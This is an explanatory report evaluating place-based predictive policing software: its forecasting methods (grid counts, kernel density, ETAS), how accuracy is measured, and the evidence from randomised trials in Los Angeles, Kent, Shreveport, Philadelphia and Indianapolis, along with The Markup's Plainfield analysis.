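# What predictive policing evaluations reveal about the risks of AI-driven geographic targeting

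## How does software choose where to send police?

Predictive policing is the use of statistical software to forecast crime, so that police can act before it happens. Police departments in the United States and Britain began trying it around 2010. It takes two forms. Place-based systems forecast where and when crime is likely, and commanders send patrols to those places. Person-based systems score individuals on how likely they are to commit a crime or fall victim to one. The best-known example is the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which rated people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The two forms need different data and can do different kinds of harm, so a trial of a place-based system is not evidence about person-based ones.

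### Why past crime is a guide to future crime

A small number of blocks, car parks and corners account for much of a city's recorded crime, often year after year. Criminologists call these areas hot spots, and concentrating patrols in them is known as hot spot policing. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, describes place-based forecasting as an extension of this practice.

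The usual explanation comes from environmental criminology, the study of how places create opportunities for crime. A petrol station that stays open late, for example, draws people together when arguments easily turn into fights. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, gave that example at a 2024 workshop, whose proceedings include the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, argued there that crime in such places stays high until somebody changes those opportunities. If that is right, last year's crime map should be a fair guide to this year's.

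Crime also follows a shorter-lived pattern, which criminologists call the near repeat, in which another crime is more likely nearby for a while after the first. Ratcliffe described work on shootings in Philadelphia, where a second shooting within 400 feet was 33% more likely than expected in the two weeks after the first. Either the same people come back, or whatever made the place vulnerable is still there.

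### Three ways to turn records into a forecast

The simplest method is to lay a grid over a police district, count the crimes in each cell over some recent period and rank the cells. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, made such maps from the previous 3, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days to compare with newer software they tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The length of the period matters a great deal. A three-day map covers so few incidents that it mostly reflects chance, while a one-year map picks out chronic trouble spots but is slow to show a new run of burglaries. One compromise is to give recent crimes more weight. For a foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia, researchers ranked hot spots on three years of crime, with the latest year at full weight, the year before at half and the earliest at a quarter.

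Counting has a problem with edges. If four burglaries happen around a point where four cells meet, each cell may get one, and none stands out. Kernel density estimation deals with this by smoothing. It replaces each crime with a small mound, highest at the crime's location and falling away with distance, and adds the mounds together, so that the surface rises wherever crimes lie close to one another. In symbols, the density at a point s is

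f(s) = (1 / nh²) Σ K(dᵢ / h)

where n is the number of crimes, dᵢ is the distance from s to crime i, K is the shape of the mound and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A narrow bandwidth gives a spiky map of individual addresses, and a wide one blurs a whole neighbourhood into a single hot spot. Analysts typically apply the method to a sliding window of several weeks. In its plain form it treats time crudely, since a crime counts in full until the day it drops out of the window.

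The third method, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence or ETAS model, comes from the study of earthquakes. Seismologists use it to describe a region with a steady rate of tremors, each of which raises the chance of further tremors for a time. Mohler and colleagues carried the idea over to crime. For each grid cell, the expected rate of crime at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the cell's constant background rate. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the cell, which happened at times tᵢ. Each adds an amount that starts at θω and decays exponentially. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is below 1, a chain of repeat crimes eventually dies out.

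The software estimates these values itself, using a standard statistical procedure called the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts from a guess and, for every pair of crimes in a cell, calculates the probability that the earlier one triggered the later one. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. The background rate comes from crime records alone, without census data or lists of bars or car parks.

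An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.2 per day, so that a new crime adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to its cell's daily rate. Cell A has a high background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, about 18 a year, but no recent crimes. Cell B has a background rate of only 0.01 but has just had a burglary.

| Days since the burglary in B | Rate in cell A | Rate in cell B | Ranked higher |
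|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.070 | B |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.059 | B |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.043 | A |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.025 | A |
| 14 | 0.050 | 0.014 | A |

B ranks above A for about two days, then falls behind. A count over the past year would have put A first throughout, and a three-day count would have put B first until the burglary was more than three days old. If the burglary had happened in A instead, A's rate would have jumped to 0.11, well above anything B could reach with a single crime. Even that is only about one crime every nine days, so on most days an officer sent to a highly ranked cell will find no crime there.

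The formula has no term for police patrols. If patrols prevent crime in a cell, its estimated risk falls as if the area had become safer on its own. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested that later models include when and where police patrol.

### One day in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trials ran in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every hour, a program on the department's records server sent the date, time, type and address of each new crime report to cloud servers, which converted the addresses into map positions. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which together made up 55% of reported crime.

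At 4 a.m. the servers re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days of records and scored every 150-by-150-metre cell in each division. Each cell matched the size of a city block in Foothill. The 20 highest-scoring cells became prediction boxes on a Google map. North Hollywood and Southwest had one set of boxes for the 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. shift and another for the night, while Foothill had a single set for 24 hours. Before each shift a commander logged in and printed a report with the map and the nearest cross streets, which officers received at roll call. Twenty boxes covered less than half a square kilometre, which was 0.38% of the land in Foothill and 1.32% in the much smaller Southwest division.

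Supervisors encouraged officers to use whatever time they had between calls to "get in the box", but did not order them to stay there. They also encouraged officers to choose their own tactics, so one team might enforce minor offences while another talked to residents. Officers logged their arrival and departure on the terminal in the car. The average visit lasted 20 minutes, and a box received about 31 minutes of police time a day. Mohler and colleagues judged detailed activity logs impractical on that scale, so the trial measured how long officers spent in the boxes but recorded little about what they did to the people they met there.

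On about half of the days, chosen at random, a human crime analyst chose the boxes, which were presented in a format that officers could not tell apart from the software's. Mohler and colleagues found the software's choices more accurate and linked them to a modest fall in crime. The analysts mostly followed recent incidents, and in Southwest only 27% of their boxes stayed in place from one analyst day to the next. By contrast, an average of 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the following day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. The background rate seems to have influenced the software's choices more than aftershocks did, so officers repeatedly visited a fairly fixed set of blocks.

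### What police records leave out

All three methods start from police records, which do not include all crime. Reported crime is recorded because a victim or witness told the police about it, and discovered crime because an officer saw it. Drug possession is the standard example of discovered crime, since nobody involved has much reason to call the police. The number of recorded burglaries therefore depends on how many happen and how willing people are to report them, while the number of recorded drug offences depends heavily on where officers spend their time and whom they search.

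Suppose two blocks each have 20 burglaries a year. Residents report 16 on the first block but only 8 on the second, where people trust the police less or have no insurance to claim on. Any of the three methods will rate the first block as about twice as risky. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* quotes Phillip Atiba Solomon, a co-founder of the Center for Policing Equity, telling journalists that "there is only reported crime data".

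SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites a 2016 Brookings Institution analysis suggesting that residents fail to report about 80% of the gunshots that the company's microphones detect. SoundThinking sells those microphones, so it has an interest in a high figure. Mohler and colleagues also accepted that victims underreport every type of crime in their trials, but answered that the software and the analysts faced the same underreporting. That is a fair defence of comparing the two forecasting methods, but it does not show where the unreported crimes took place.

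Developers can choose which records to use. Ferguson noted that forecasts can differ depending on whether they draw on calls for service, arrests or all reported crimes, and that the earthquake-inspired tool used no arrest data. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* lists the crimes that the company's current patrol software forecasts: gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, vehicle theft and other theft. The company says it leaves out misdemeanours and nuisance offences because police presence drives those numbers, so including them can send officers back to the same area repeatedly. If that description is accurate, the forecast excludes most discovered crime, but it does not correct for uneven reporting.

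### PredPol and its successors

Predictive policing became more popular in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop models in 2009 and supported projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011, according to the R Street Institute.

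PredPol, the company that made prediction boxes well known, grew out of the same research as the first Los Angeles trial and launched in 2012, after that trial had begun. Two of the seven people who wrote the 2015 trial paper, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company, and five of the seven held stock in it. They disclosed this, but it is still a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the product.

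Competitors took other approaches. Ferguson described one system that combined past crimes with the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Another mapped a city's physical features to find spots where several risks overlapped, and was meant to prompt both patrols and changes to the place itself, such as better lighting.

PredPol spread widely for a time. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions, found in unsecured cloud storage, that the company had delivered to 38 US agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. The software was inexpensive, with one department's contract listing $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. On 4 March 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica. In a notice reprinted in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Geolitica* (2021), it said that the phrase "predictive policing"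 had come to include facial recognition and predictions about individuals. In autumn 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica would shut down at the end of the year. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) noted that SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineering team.

ResourceRouter is SoundThinking's current product of this type. It adds weather, holidays, events and the locations of liquor outlets to the crime records, and it directs an officer to a place within the beat for a timed period, often 15 minutes. The company also says that the software limits how often officers return to the same spot. The number of departments using it is hard to establish. SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customers more than doubled in 2024, without giving a figure, and named the police of South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana,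 among the users. The 319 customers in its annual report are for all its products, and the chief executive's letter in the same report does not include ResourceRouter among the four main product lines. Ferguson's account suggests that a count of departments would mislead anyway, because many of the early programmes ended or changed form while predictive analytics became a common component of ordinary police software.

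ResourceRouter is an example of that blending. SoundThinking states that its forecasts use no arrest, social media or personal data, but the map that shows officers the forecasts can also show warrant information and "possible gang areas."

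## Do the forecasts predict crime better than simpler methods?

In trials in Kent and Los Angeles, more crimes fell inside the ETAS software's boxes than inside boxes drawn by crime analysts or taken from a map of the past week's crimes. Part of the software's advantage may have come from using a year of records, while the maps it beat used only days. Even so, nearly all of the software's boxes had no crime during the shift they covered.

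### Three ways to score a forecast

The hit rate is the share of all crimes that fall inside the boxes. A police force can raise it by drawing more boxes, and a forecast that flagged the whole city would score 100%.

The predictive accuracy index, or PAI, corrects for this by dividing the hit rate by the share of land flagged. Boxes placed at random would score about 1. Judges of a 2017 contest to forecast calls to the police in Portland, Oregon, scored entries on the PAI and a related measure of efficiency, according to Amstat News (2018), the magazine of the American Statistical Association.

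Precision is the share of boxes in which a crime occurs. It matters most to the officer sent to a box and to the people the officer meets there.

The three can differ widely, as they did in Maidstone, a police division in Kent. Over 58 days in early 2013, the ETAS software flagged 20 boxes for each of two daily shifts, or about 2,320 boxes in all. Police recorded 615 crimes of the target types, and 60 of them fell inside a flagged box.

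| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60 ÷ 615 crimes | 9.8% |
| PAI | 9.76% ÷ 0.1145% of the land | 85 |
| Precision | at most 60 ÷ 2,320 boxes | 2.6% |

The forecast looks very good on the second measure and poor on the third. Precision is low partly because crime is so rare at this scale. Maidstone had about five target crimes per shift for 20 boxes, so even a perfect forecast would have scored no more than about 27%.

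A different weakness of the PAI is that it rises with the size of the territory. If Maidstone's boundary had included another 393 square kilometres of empty farmland, its PAI would have doubled with the same forecast boxes. ETAS scored 85 in Maidstone, 56 in Sevenoaks (also in Kent) and 3.5 in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, which is less than a tenth of the size of either Kent division. Mohler and colleagues therefore caution against comparing scores between regions and instead compare methods within one region.

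### The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

A silent test runs a forecast on live data without giving it to officers, so that patrols cannot change the result. In Kent, officers saw neither the software's boxes nor the analyst's, and the researchers scored both on the same days. In Southwest, officers patrolled one set each day, chosen at random, and the researchers scored the other set, which officers had not seen. This gave each method a different 117 days. The last column below shows the scores the researchers would have got by ranking cells on the number of crimes in the previous seven days.

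| Division | Land flagged | ETAS | Analyst | 7-day count map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 0.11% | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 38 of 615 (6.2%) |
| Sevenoaks | 0.12% | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 20 of 576 (3.5%) |
| Southwest | 1.32% | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 27 of 933 (2.9%) |

Mohler and colleagues call the ratio between the first two hit rates the "boost", and it was 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 in the three divisions. The software did better in all three, but the counts are small. In Maidstone its lead was 18 crimes over 58 days. The reported p-values for Kent, 0.03 and 0.04, come from one-tailed tests, which can only detect a difference in the software's favour. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The Southwest result is much stronger. ETAS also had about twice the analysts' hit rate in the field trials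 (4.2% against 2.2% across three Los Angeles divisions), though patrols may have affected those figures.

The analysts were a fairly weak benchmark. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the boxes, mostly studying where known prolific offenders lived and worked, and the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours on recent crime maps. None of the three in the silent tests did significantly better than the seven-day count, and the Southwest analyst did slightly worse. Across the five divisions, 8% to 19% of the analysts' boxes had no crime at any point in the experiment. Mohler and colleagues suggest that picking 20 locations every shift may strain a person's working memory.

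The seven-day map was also a weak baseline. A week in Maidstone produced about 75 target crimes across more than 17,000 cells, so the map had little data for ranking them. ETAS used 365 days of records. The natural comparison would have been a simple count over the same 365 days, which the silent tests did not include. Mohler and colleagues respond that similar models beat long-term hot spot maps in earlier studies on historical data. They also note that a long-term map is a special case of their formula in which crimes trigger no aftershocks. That makes the missing comparison more important, because it would have shown how much modeling aftershocks improved the forecasts.

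### Boxes that hardly moved

In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were chosen again the next day, and 62% remained after a month. If each box had a 3% chance of being dropped for good each day, only about 40% would have remained. The difference implies a stable core of places, with a few boxes at the edge of the top 20 dropping out and coming back. By contrast, only 3% of the analysts' boxes were still in place after thirty days.

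The trial's stated purpose was to test whether police could anticipate and disrupt hot spots that change from day to day, but the software mostly picked places that did not change. Kristian Lum, who co-wrote a 2016 paper testing the PredPol algorithm, told Vice in 2019 that the algorithm could be summarised as a moving average.

Hot spots tend to last, so this is not a sign of bad forecasting. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A forecast that keeps returning to such blocks should beat an analyst who relies on last week's incidents, and it did. But a map of the past year's crime, redrawn every month, might have captured much of the same gain, which weakens the case for buying a daily forecast. The few boxes that did move may also have accounted for a good part of the software's lead, and the published figures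 don't show which is true.

### The Plainfield analysis

The Markup tested the commercial product in 2023, using its 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The reporters needed a place where police had not acted on the forecasts, since patrols might deter the predicted crimes. Plainfield's police had bought the software and supplied it with data but, officials said, never used it to direct patrols. Between 25 February and 18 December, it produced 23,760 predictions, about 80 a day, for only around 360 locations. Officers visited 129 of the predicted boxes, by coincidence according to the department, and The Markup excluded those from its main analysis.

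Each prediction was for one type of crime, in a box about 500 feet across, during a shift of just over 11 hours. The reporters counted a prediction as a success if police reports later showed a crime of that type in that place and shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which made successes more likely.

Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 unpatrolled predictions matched a reported crime, a rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722) and 0.1% for burglary. Including the patrolled boxes made no significant difference. The Markup also found that the software had anticipated 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the predicted types, or 10%. The reporters could check predictions only against reported crimes, so some they scored as failures may have matched crimes that nobody reported. They published their code and data, so others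 can repeat the analysis.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings. It had earlier told police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime, according to a thesis by Elgin's police chief. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant praising a prediction made ten feet from a restaurant robbery. Guarino did not recognise the incident, and even if it happened, one near hit among more than 20,000 predictions is weak evidence. SoundThinking, which took on Geolitica's customers, said it had not bought the prediction code, so the Plainfield figures are not a test of its current product.

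### How a twofold boost and a 0.5% success rate fit together

The two results come from closely related software. *Predictive Policing*, a mathematical survey by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong (2024), identifies the model in the Los Angeles trial as the basis of PredPol's patent. The results differ mainly because they measure different things. The boost compares one forecast with another, while The Markup's success rate is a form of precision.

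Measured by precision, the trial's results look much like Plainfield's. In Southwest, the software flagged about 4,680 boxes over its 117 silent days, and 46 crimes fell inside them, or about one for every 100 boxes. The analyst's rate was about one for every 230. The software's rate was 2.2 times the analyst's, but about 99% of its boxes had no target crime.

Plainfield's rate was lower still because the city had few crimes to predict, about one a day of the relevant types against 80 predictions. Even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. Southwest had about eight crimes a day for 40 boxes. The trial also counted any of its target crimes as a hit, while The Markup required the crime to be of the predicted type.

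The Markup concluded that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". A rough calculation suggests that this is fair for burglary but too harsh for violent crime. In Plainfield, which covers about six square miles, the robbery and assault predictions, at about 19 a day, covered at most 2% of the city's area and hours. They contained 20 of the 139 robberies and assaults (14%), about seven times the share expected by chance. The burglary predictions covered up to 3.4% and contained 7% of burglaries, about twice the share expected by chance. Any map of past crime would also beat chance, but The Markup did not test one, so its analysis cannot show whether Plainfield would have done better with a simpler method.

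Low precision still matters in practice because most visits send police to places where none of the predicted crimes will happen that day. Even when a forecast is right, an officer who spends 20 minutes in a box during an 11-hour window is very unlikely to be there when the crime happens. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early academic paper by two of Geolitica's founders, told The Markup that "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

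### Comparisons since 2024

Of a few more recent comparisons by independent researchers, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the one missing from the silent tests. The researchers rebuilt the PredPol model from the 2015 paper and ran it on Baltimore crime records against two kernel density maps, one using a month of crime and the other about a year. They simulated 300 days under eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. PredPol had the best average accuracy in seven scenarios, and the one-month map had the worst in six. On the final day, however, the one-year map was ahead in six.

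That fits the idea that a long memory accounts for much of the software's advantage, although a single day's result is noisy. Accuracy in this study is the share of crimes that simulated officers detected, rather than a hit rate, assuming each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of noticing any crime there. Whole neighbourhoods are also much larger than prediction boxes.

Newer machine learning has not removed the precision problem. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025), Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli trained a neural network on crime, census and mobile-location data from Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It forecast whether any crime would occur in a cell of 0.2 square kilometres, about nine times the size of a prediction box, over the next 12 hours. The network found more than 65% of the cells where crime occurred, while two older methods, logistic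 regression and random forests, found fewer than 30%. But it flagged at least six times as many cells as had a crime, and fewer than 10% of the flagged cells had one. When the researchers also counted a crime in a neighbouring cell as a success, precision rose to about 50%. They deliberately left out ETAS-type models, saying a fair comparison would need a more elaborate network, and they did not test a simple count of past crimes.

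That omission matters because simple counts can be hard to outperform. *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically* found that, in a large Swedish municipality, counting past crimes performed quite well compared with kernel density estimation for every type of crime studied. *Deep Learning Based Crime Prediction Models* (2024) noted that even the newer models had rarely been compared directly with one another. None of these studies compares ETAS with a one-year count of crimes in boxes small enough to patrol, the comparison a police department would need before paying for the software.

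## Did patrolling the predicted places reduce crime?

Criminologists have good evidence that concentrating police in hot spots reduces crime. *The Indianapolis Harmspot Policing Experiment* cites a review of 65 studies that reached that conclusion. But many of the programmes studied used far more police time than forecasting software usually directs. In Philadelphia's foot-patrol experiment, officers walked their hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, while a prediction box in Los Angeles got about half an hour of patrol a day. Philadelphia recorded 23% fewer crimes in its hot spots than in comparison areas.

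Researchers have tested forecasts at these lower levels of patrol in randomised trials in four American cities. In Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia, crime was not significantly lower on the days or in the districts where officers had the forecasts, but all three trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. A trial in Indianapolis found a benefit per police visit but did not compare total crime. The best-known positive result, a 7.4% reduction in Los Angeles, does not come from the randomised comparison.

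### Where the 7.4% comes from

The Los Angeles field trials covered 510 days in three police divisions. Officers received the software's boxes on 249 randomly chosen days and an analyst's boxes on the other 261. This random assignment makes the trials a strong test of whether crime was lower on the software's days.

Mohler and colleagues used the data to ask something else. Officers spent about ten hours a day in the boxes of each division, but the total varied widely from day to day. The researchers therefore fitted a line relating each day's crime to that day's patrol time:

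crimes in the division = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Each division had its own baseline, μ. On days with the software's predictions, the slope β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division, or 7.4% of the 58 that the fitted line predicts with no patrol in the boxes. On days with the analysts' predictions, the slope was −0.00047, about half as steep, and not statistically significant.

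The trial randomised which boxes officers received, but not how long they spent there. Officers patrolled the boxes between calls, so they had less time for them on busy days. Suppose patrols had no effect, but officers had 300 more minutes to patrol the boxes on quiet days, when there were also 0.3 fewer crimes. The fitted line would still show one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes, almost exactly the published slope. Patrol time in the boxes also rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and the model has no term for season, so any fall in crime over the same months would look like an effect of patrol.

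Mohler and colleagues point out that, because the days were assigned at random, patrol time and tactics did not depend on whose boxes officers had. They are right, so busy days should distort both slopes about equally, and the fair test is whether the two slopes differ. The difference is 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067. That is only about 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Mastrobuoni (2019), in *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, a study of police software in Milan, also describes the Los Angeles evidence on patrol time as "not experimental".

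### Crime on the two kinds of day

Mohler and colleagues did not report average daily crime for the software's days and the analysts' days, so these averages are the crime counts in their tables divided by the number of days.

| Division | Days (software / analyst) | Crimes per day, software | Crimes per day, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 / 62 | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 / 82 | 8.73 | 8.93 |
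| Southwest | 117 / 117 | 8.38 | 8.43 |

The Southwest figure for analyst days uses the full count of 986 crimes from the silent-test results. The field-trial table gives 936 because it leaves out shifts when the analyst drew fewer than 20 boxes.

Crime was lower in all three divisions on days when police used the software's predictions, but only by about 1% overall, or 0.08 crimes a day. If daily crime varies as much as random events normally do, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 5%.

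This does not disprove the 7.4% figure, which compares patrolling the software's boxes with not patrolling them. Both kinds of patrol may have prevented some crime. But if the two slopes measured the real effects of patrol, patrolling the software's boxes should have prevented about 0.35 more crimes a day than patrolling the analysts' boxes. The observed difference is less than a quarter of that, because the fitted lines predict more crime on the software's days even with no patrol at all, by 0.15 to 0.33 crimes a day depending on the division. Days picked at random should not differ in that way, so part of the steeper slope is probably noise. The trial was too small to settle the matter, though, since a real difference of 0.35 would also fall within the margin of error.

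In the Southwest silent test, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the software's boxes, so preventing all of them would have cut crime there by only 4.7%. A 7.4% reduction would have required patrols to prevent crime outside the boxes too. Mohler and colleagues think they did, because someone who sees an officer in a box may lie low for hours, and may see another officer when they come out again. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on what happens in the surrounding streets.

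A more direct comparison slightly favours the software. Once officers patrolled the software's boxes in Southwest, the share of crime inside them fell from 4.7% to 3.9%, while the analyst's share barely changed. But that was a drop from 46 crimes to 38, which could easily be due to chance.

Mohler and colleagues defend randomising days rather than police districts because it meant that the same officers faced the same conditions on both kinds of day. No two districts have the same officers or crime problems. But if deterrence lasted more than a day, the software's patrols would also reduce crime on analyst days, and the measured difference between the two conditions would shrink. The researchers cite evidence that a patrol's effect fades within about two hours, and they suggest that later trials could leave gaps between conditions or randomise by week.

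They also projected that using the software across Los Angeles would save $17.3 million a year compared with no patrol in the boxes. That estimate rests on the 7.4% figure and does not deduct the cost of the officers' time, about ten hours a day in each division. Most of the researchers held PredPol stock, so they stood to profit from the result most useful for selling the product, though their published tables allow others to check it.

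### Shreveport: a null result from a trial that came apart

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a crime forecasting model they had built themselves. They grouped six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use the forecasts from June to December. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the experiment for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

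The model estimated the probability of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Maps showed squares with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red, and officers on overtime patrolled the colored squares. The three control districts also ran overtime patrols against property crime, but sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered. So this trial, like the one in Los Angeles, compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

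Compared with the same months of 2011, average property crime per district fell from 357 to 318 in the forecast districts and from 324 to 300 in the control districts. The fall was 16 crimes per district larger in the forecast districts, but the standard error of that difference was 54. RAND concluded that there was no statistical evidence that the programme reduced crime.

The police did not carry out the trial as planned, so it is hard to know what it tested. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but they never held the meetings. One command, which ran two of the forecast districts, put two officers in each car and excused them from routine calls. These officers stopped people for minor violations, asked about local property crime and concentrated on those with serious records. The other command sent out single officers who also answered calls, and it focused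 on truancy and drugs. Over the seven months, the first command logged 4,062 officer hours in its two districts and the second logged 1,172 in its one.

Staffing also fell sharply. Officers in the forecast districts worked 1,100 to 1,300 hours a month on the programme from June to August, but only 410 in September and never much more than 440 a month after that. RAND attributes the drop to leave, illness, injuries and better overtime elsewhere, and in one district partly to a shortage of cars with air conditioning. The control districts stepped up their own operations in November and December to deal with the theft of holiday presents.

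The most encouraging result is that, over the first four months, property crime in the two districts under the more active command was 35% lower than in their matched control districts, measured against the previous year. RAND warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because the analysis was exploratory and involved 18 statistical tests, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years. Crime also stayed lower in September and October, after patrol hours had fallen by more than half. In the third district, crime did not change significantly. If the early drop was real, it may have come from the extra officers and their tactics, since all three districts used the same model.

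RAND also calculated the trial's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if crime fell by about 30% in the forecast districts. For the differences it observed, its power was only about 10% to 30%. It would probably have missed a 10% reduction in property crime.

The predicted hot spots changed so little from month to month that officers in the more active command, when given new maps, said they already knew where the hot spots were. They credited the patrols with bringing in better information and improving relations with residents. RAND found that the forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less on these operations than the control districts, but this is a saving only if both groups would otherwise have spent the same.

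### Philadelphia: marked cars and very few crimes

The Philadelphia trial is the most careful of the group and the least affected by commercial interests. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues state in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020) that none of them had a financial stake in the software or its vendors. The trial used HunchLab, a competitor to PredPol that combined past crime with census data, the layout of the city and the time of day, week and year. ShotSpotter, now SoundThinking, bought HunchLab in 2018.

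The researchers compared different ways for police to use a crime forecast. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call and went there when they could. A second group added a marked patrol car that worked only in those areas, and a third added an unmarked car instead, often with officers in plain clothes. The fourth group policed as usual without access to the software. The trial covered property crime from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. in summer 2015 and violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. the following winter. The researchers randomly reassigned the districts before the second phase.

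Each day the software picked three 500-foot squares per district. Because officers had to drive through neighbouring streets to patrol a square, the researchers also counted crime in the adjoining squares. The table shows the estimated change in each group compared with policing as usual.

| Police response | Property crime | 95% interval for property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-call briefing only | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |
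| Briefing and marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |
| Briefing and unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Property crime with marked cars was also about 40% lower than in the control districts during the eight hours after the patrols ended, which came closer to significance (p = 0.07). Ratcliffe and colleagues argue that the size of the marked-car effect matters more than its p-value, and they place it "among the first positive robust empirical findings" on a tactic linked to predictive policing. "Robust" seems too strong for an estimate whose interval runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Still, the result fits what is known about visible patrol and makes marked cars the obvious choice for a larger trial.

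The intervals are wide because few crimes occurred in the predicted areas. Over the property phase, the five control districts recorded only 68 property crimes in the areas the software picked, out of 489 district-wide during the same shifts. A 31% reduction would mean about 21 fewer crimes across five districts in three months, or roughly 4% of daytime property crime there. In the violent-crime phase, the control areas had just 24 crimes, so the apparent increases in the last column are mostly noise.

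The software may have looked worse than it was because it had to choose three squares in every district, even quiet ones, and because the researchers let it vary its choices slightly so that officers would not get bored with the same streets. The cars also did not stay in the target areas all day. On 79 ride-alongs in the property phase, at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas during only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. The cars had no location trackers, so the researchers could not measure patrol time more precisely. Officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars.

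Even if the marked cars had clearly reduced crime, the trial could not have separated the effect of the software from the effect of having a police car on those streets for several hours. That would have required a comparison with dedicated cars sent to places chosen by an analyst or from a simple map, and no district did this.

### Results that favour forecasting

The Indianapolis trial ran for 100 days in summer 2019 and used a model from the same family as the Los Angeles one. PredPol co-founder George Mohler was again one of the researchers. The researchers paired the city's 78 patrol beats by past harm and randomly assigned one beat in each pair to "harm spots" and the other to violent-crime hot spots. To find harm spots, the software multiplied the expected number of each type of event by its estimated cost to society, such as $21,398 for a robbery or $3,922 for a drug overdose, and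 added up the results. It picked three squares per beat for every three-hour period.

Carter and colleagues report that a ten-minute visit to a harm spot lowered social harm by $38.60, while visits to crime hot spots had no significant effect. Violent crime was also lower in the harm spots (p = 0.04), but vehicle crashes, which many of the visits aimed to prevent, were slightly higher.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The significant result is the difference of about $89 in harm per visit between the treatment and control groups. More than half of that difference comes from the control group, where each visit was associated with $50 more harm, an increase that was not itself significant. The $38.60 saving in the treatment group also falls short of the usual threshold for significance, at roughly 1.4 to 1.7 standard errors from zero, based on the published standard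 errors. The timing of officers' visits was not random either, so these figures have the same problem with busy periods as those from Los Angeles.

The trial had no group of beats with ordinary patrol. In harm-spot beats, officers mostly parked in view at places with many crashes or handed out leaflets about drug treatment, while in the other group of beats they mostly drove around. Officers made about 6,000 visits in all, less than one per beat per day. Carter and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect an effect on a whole beat.

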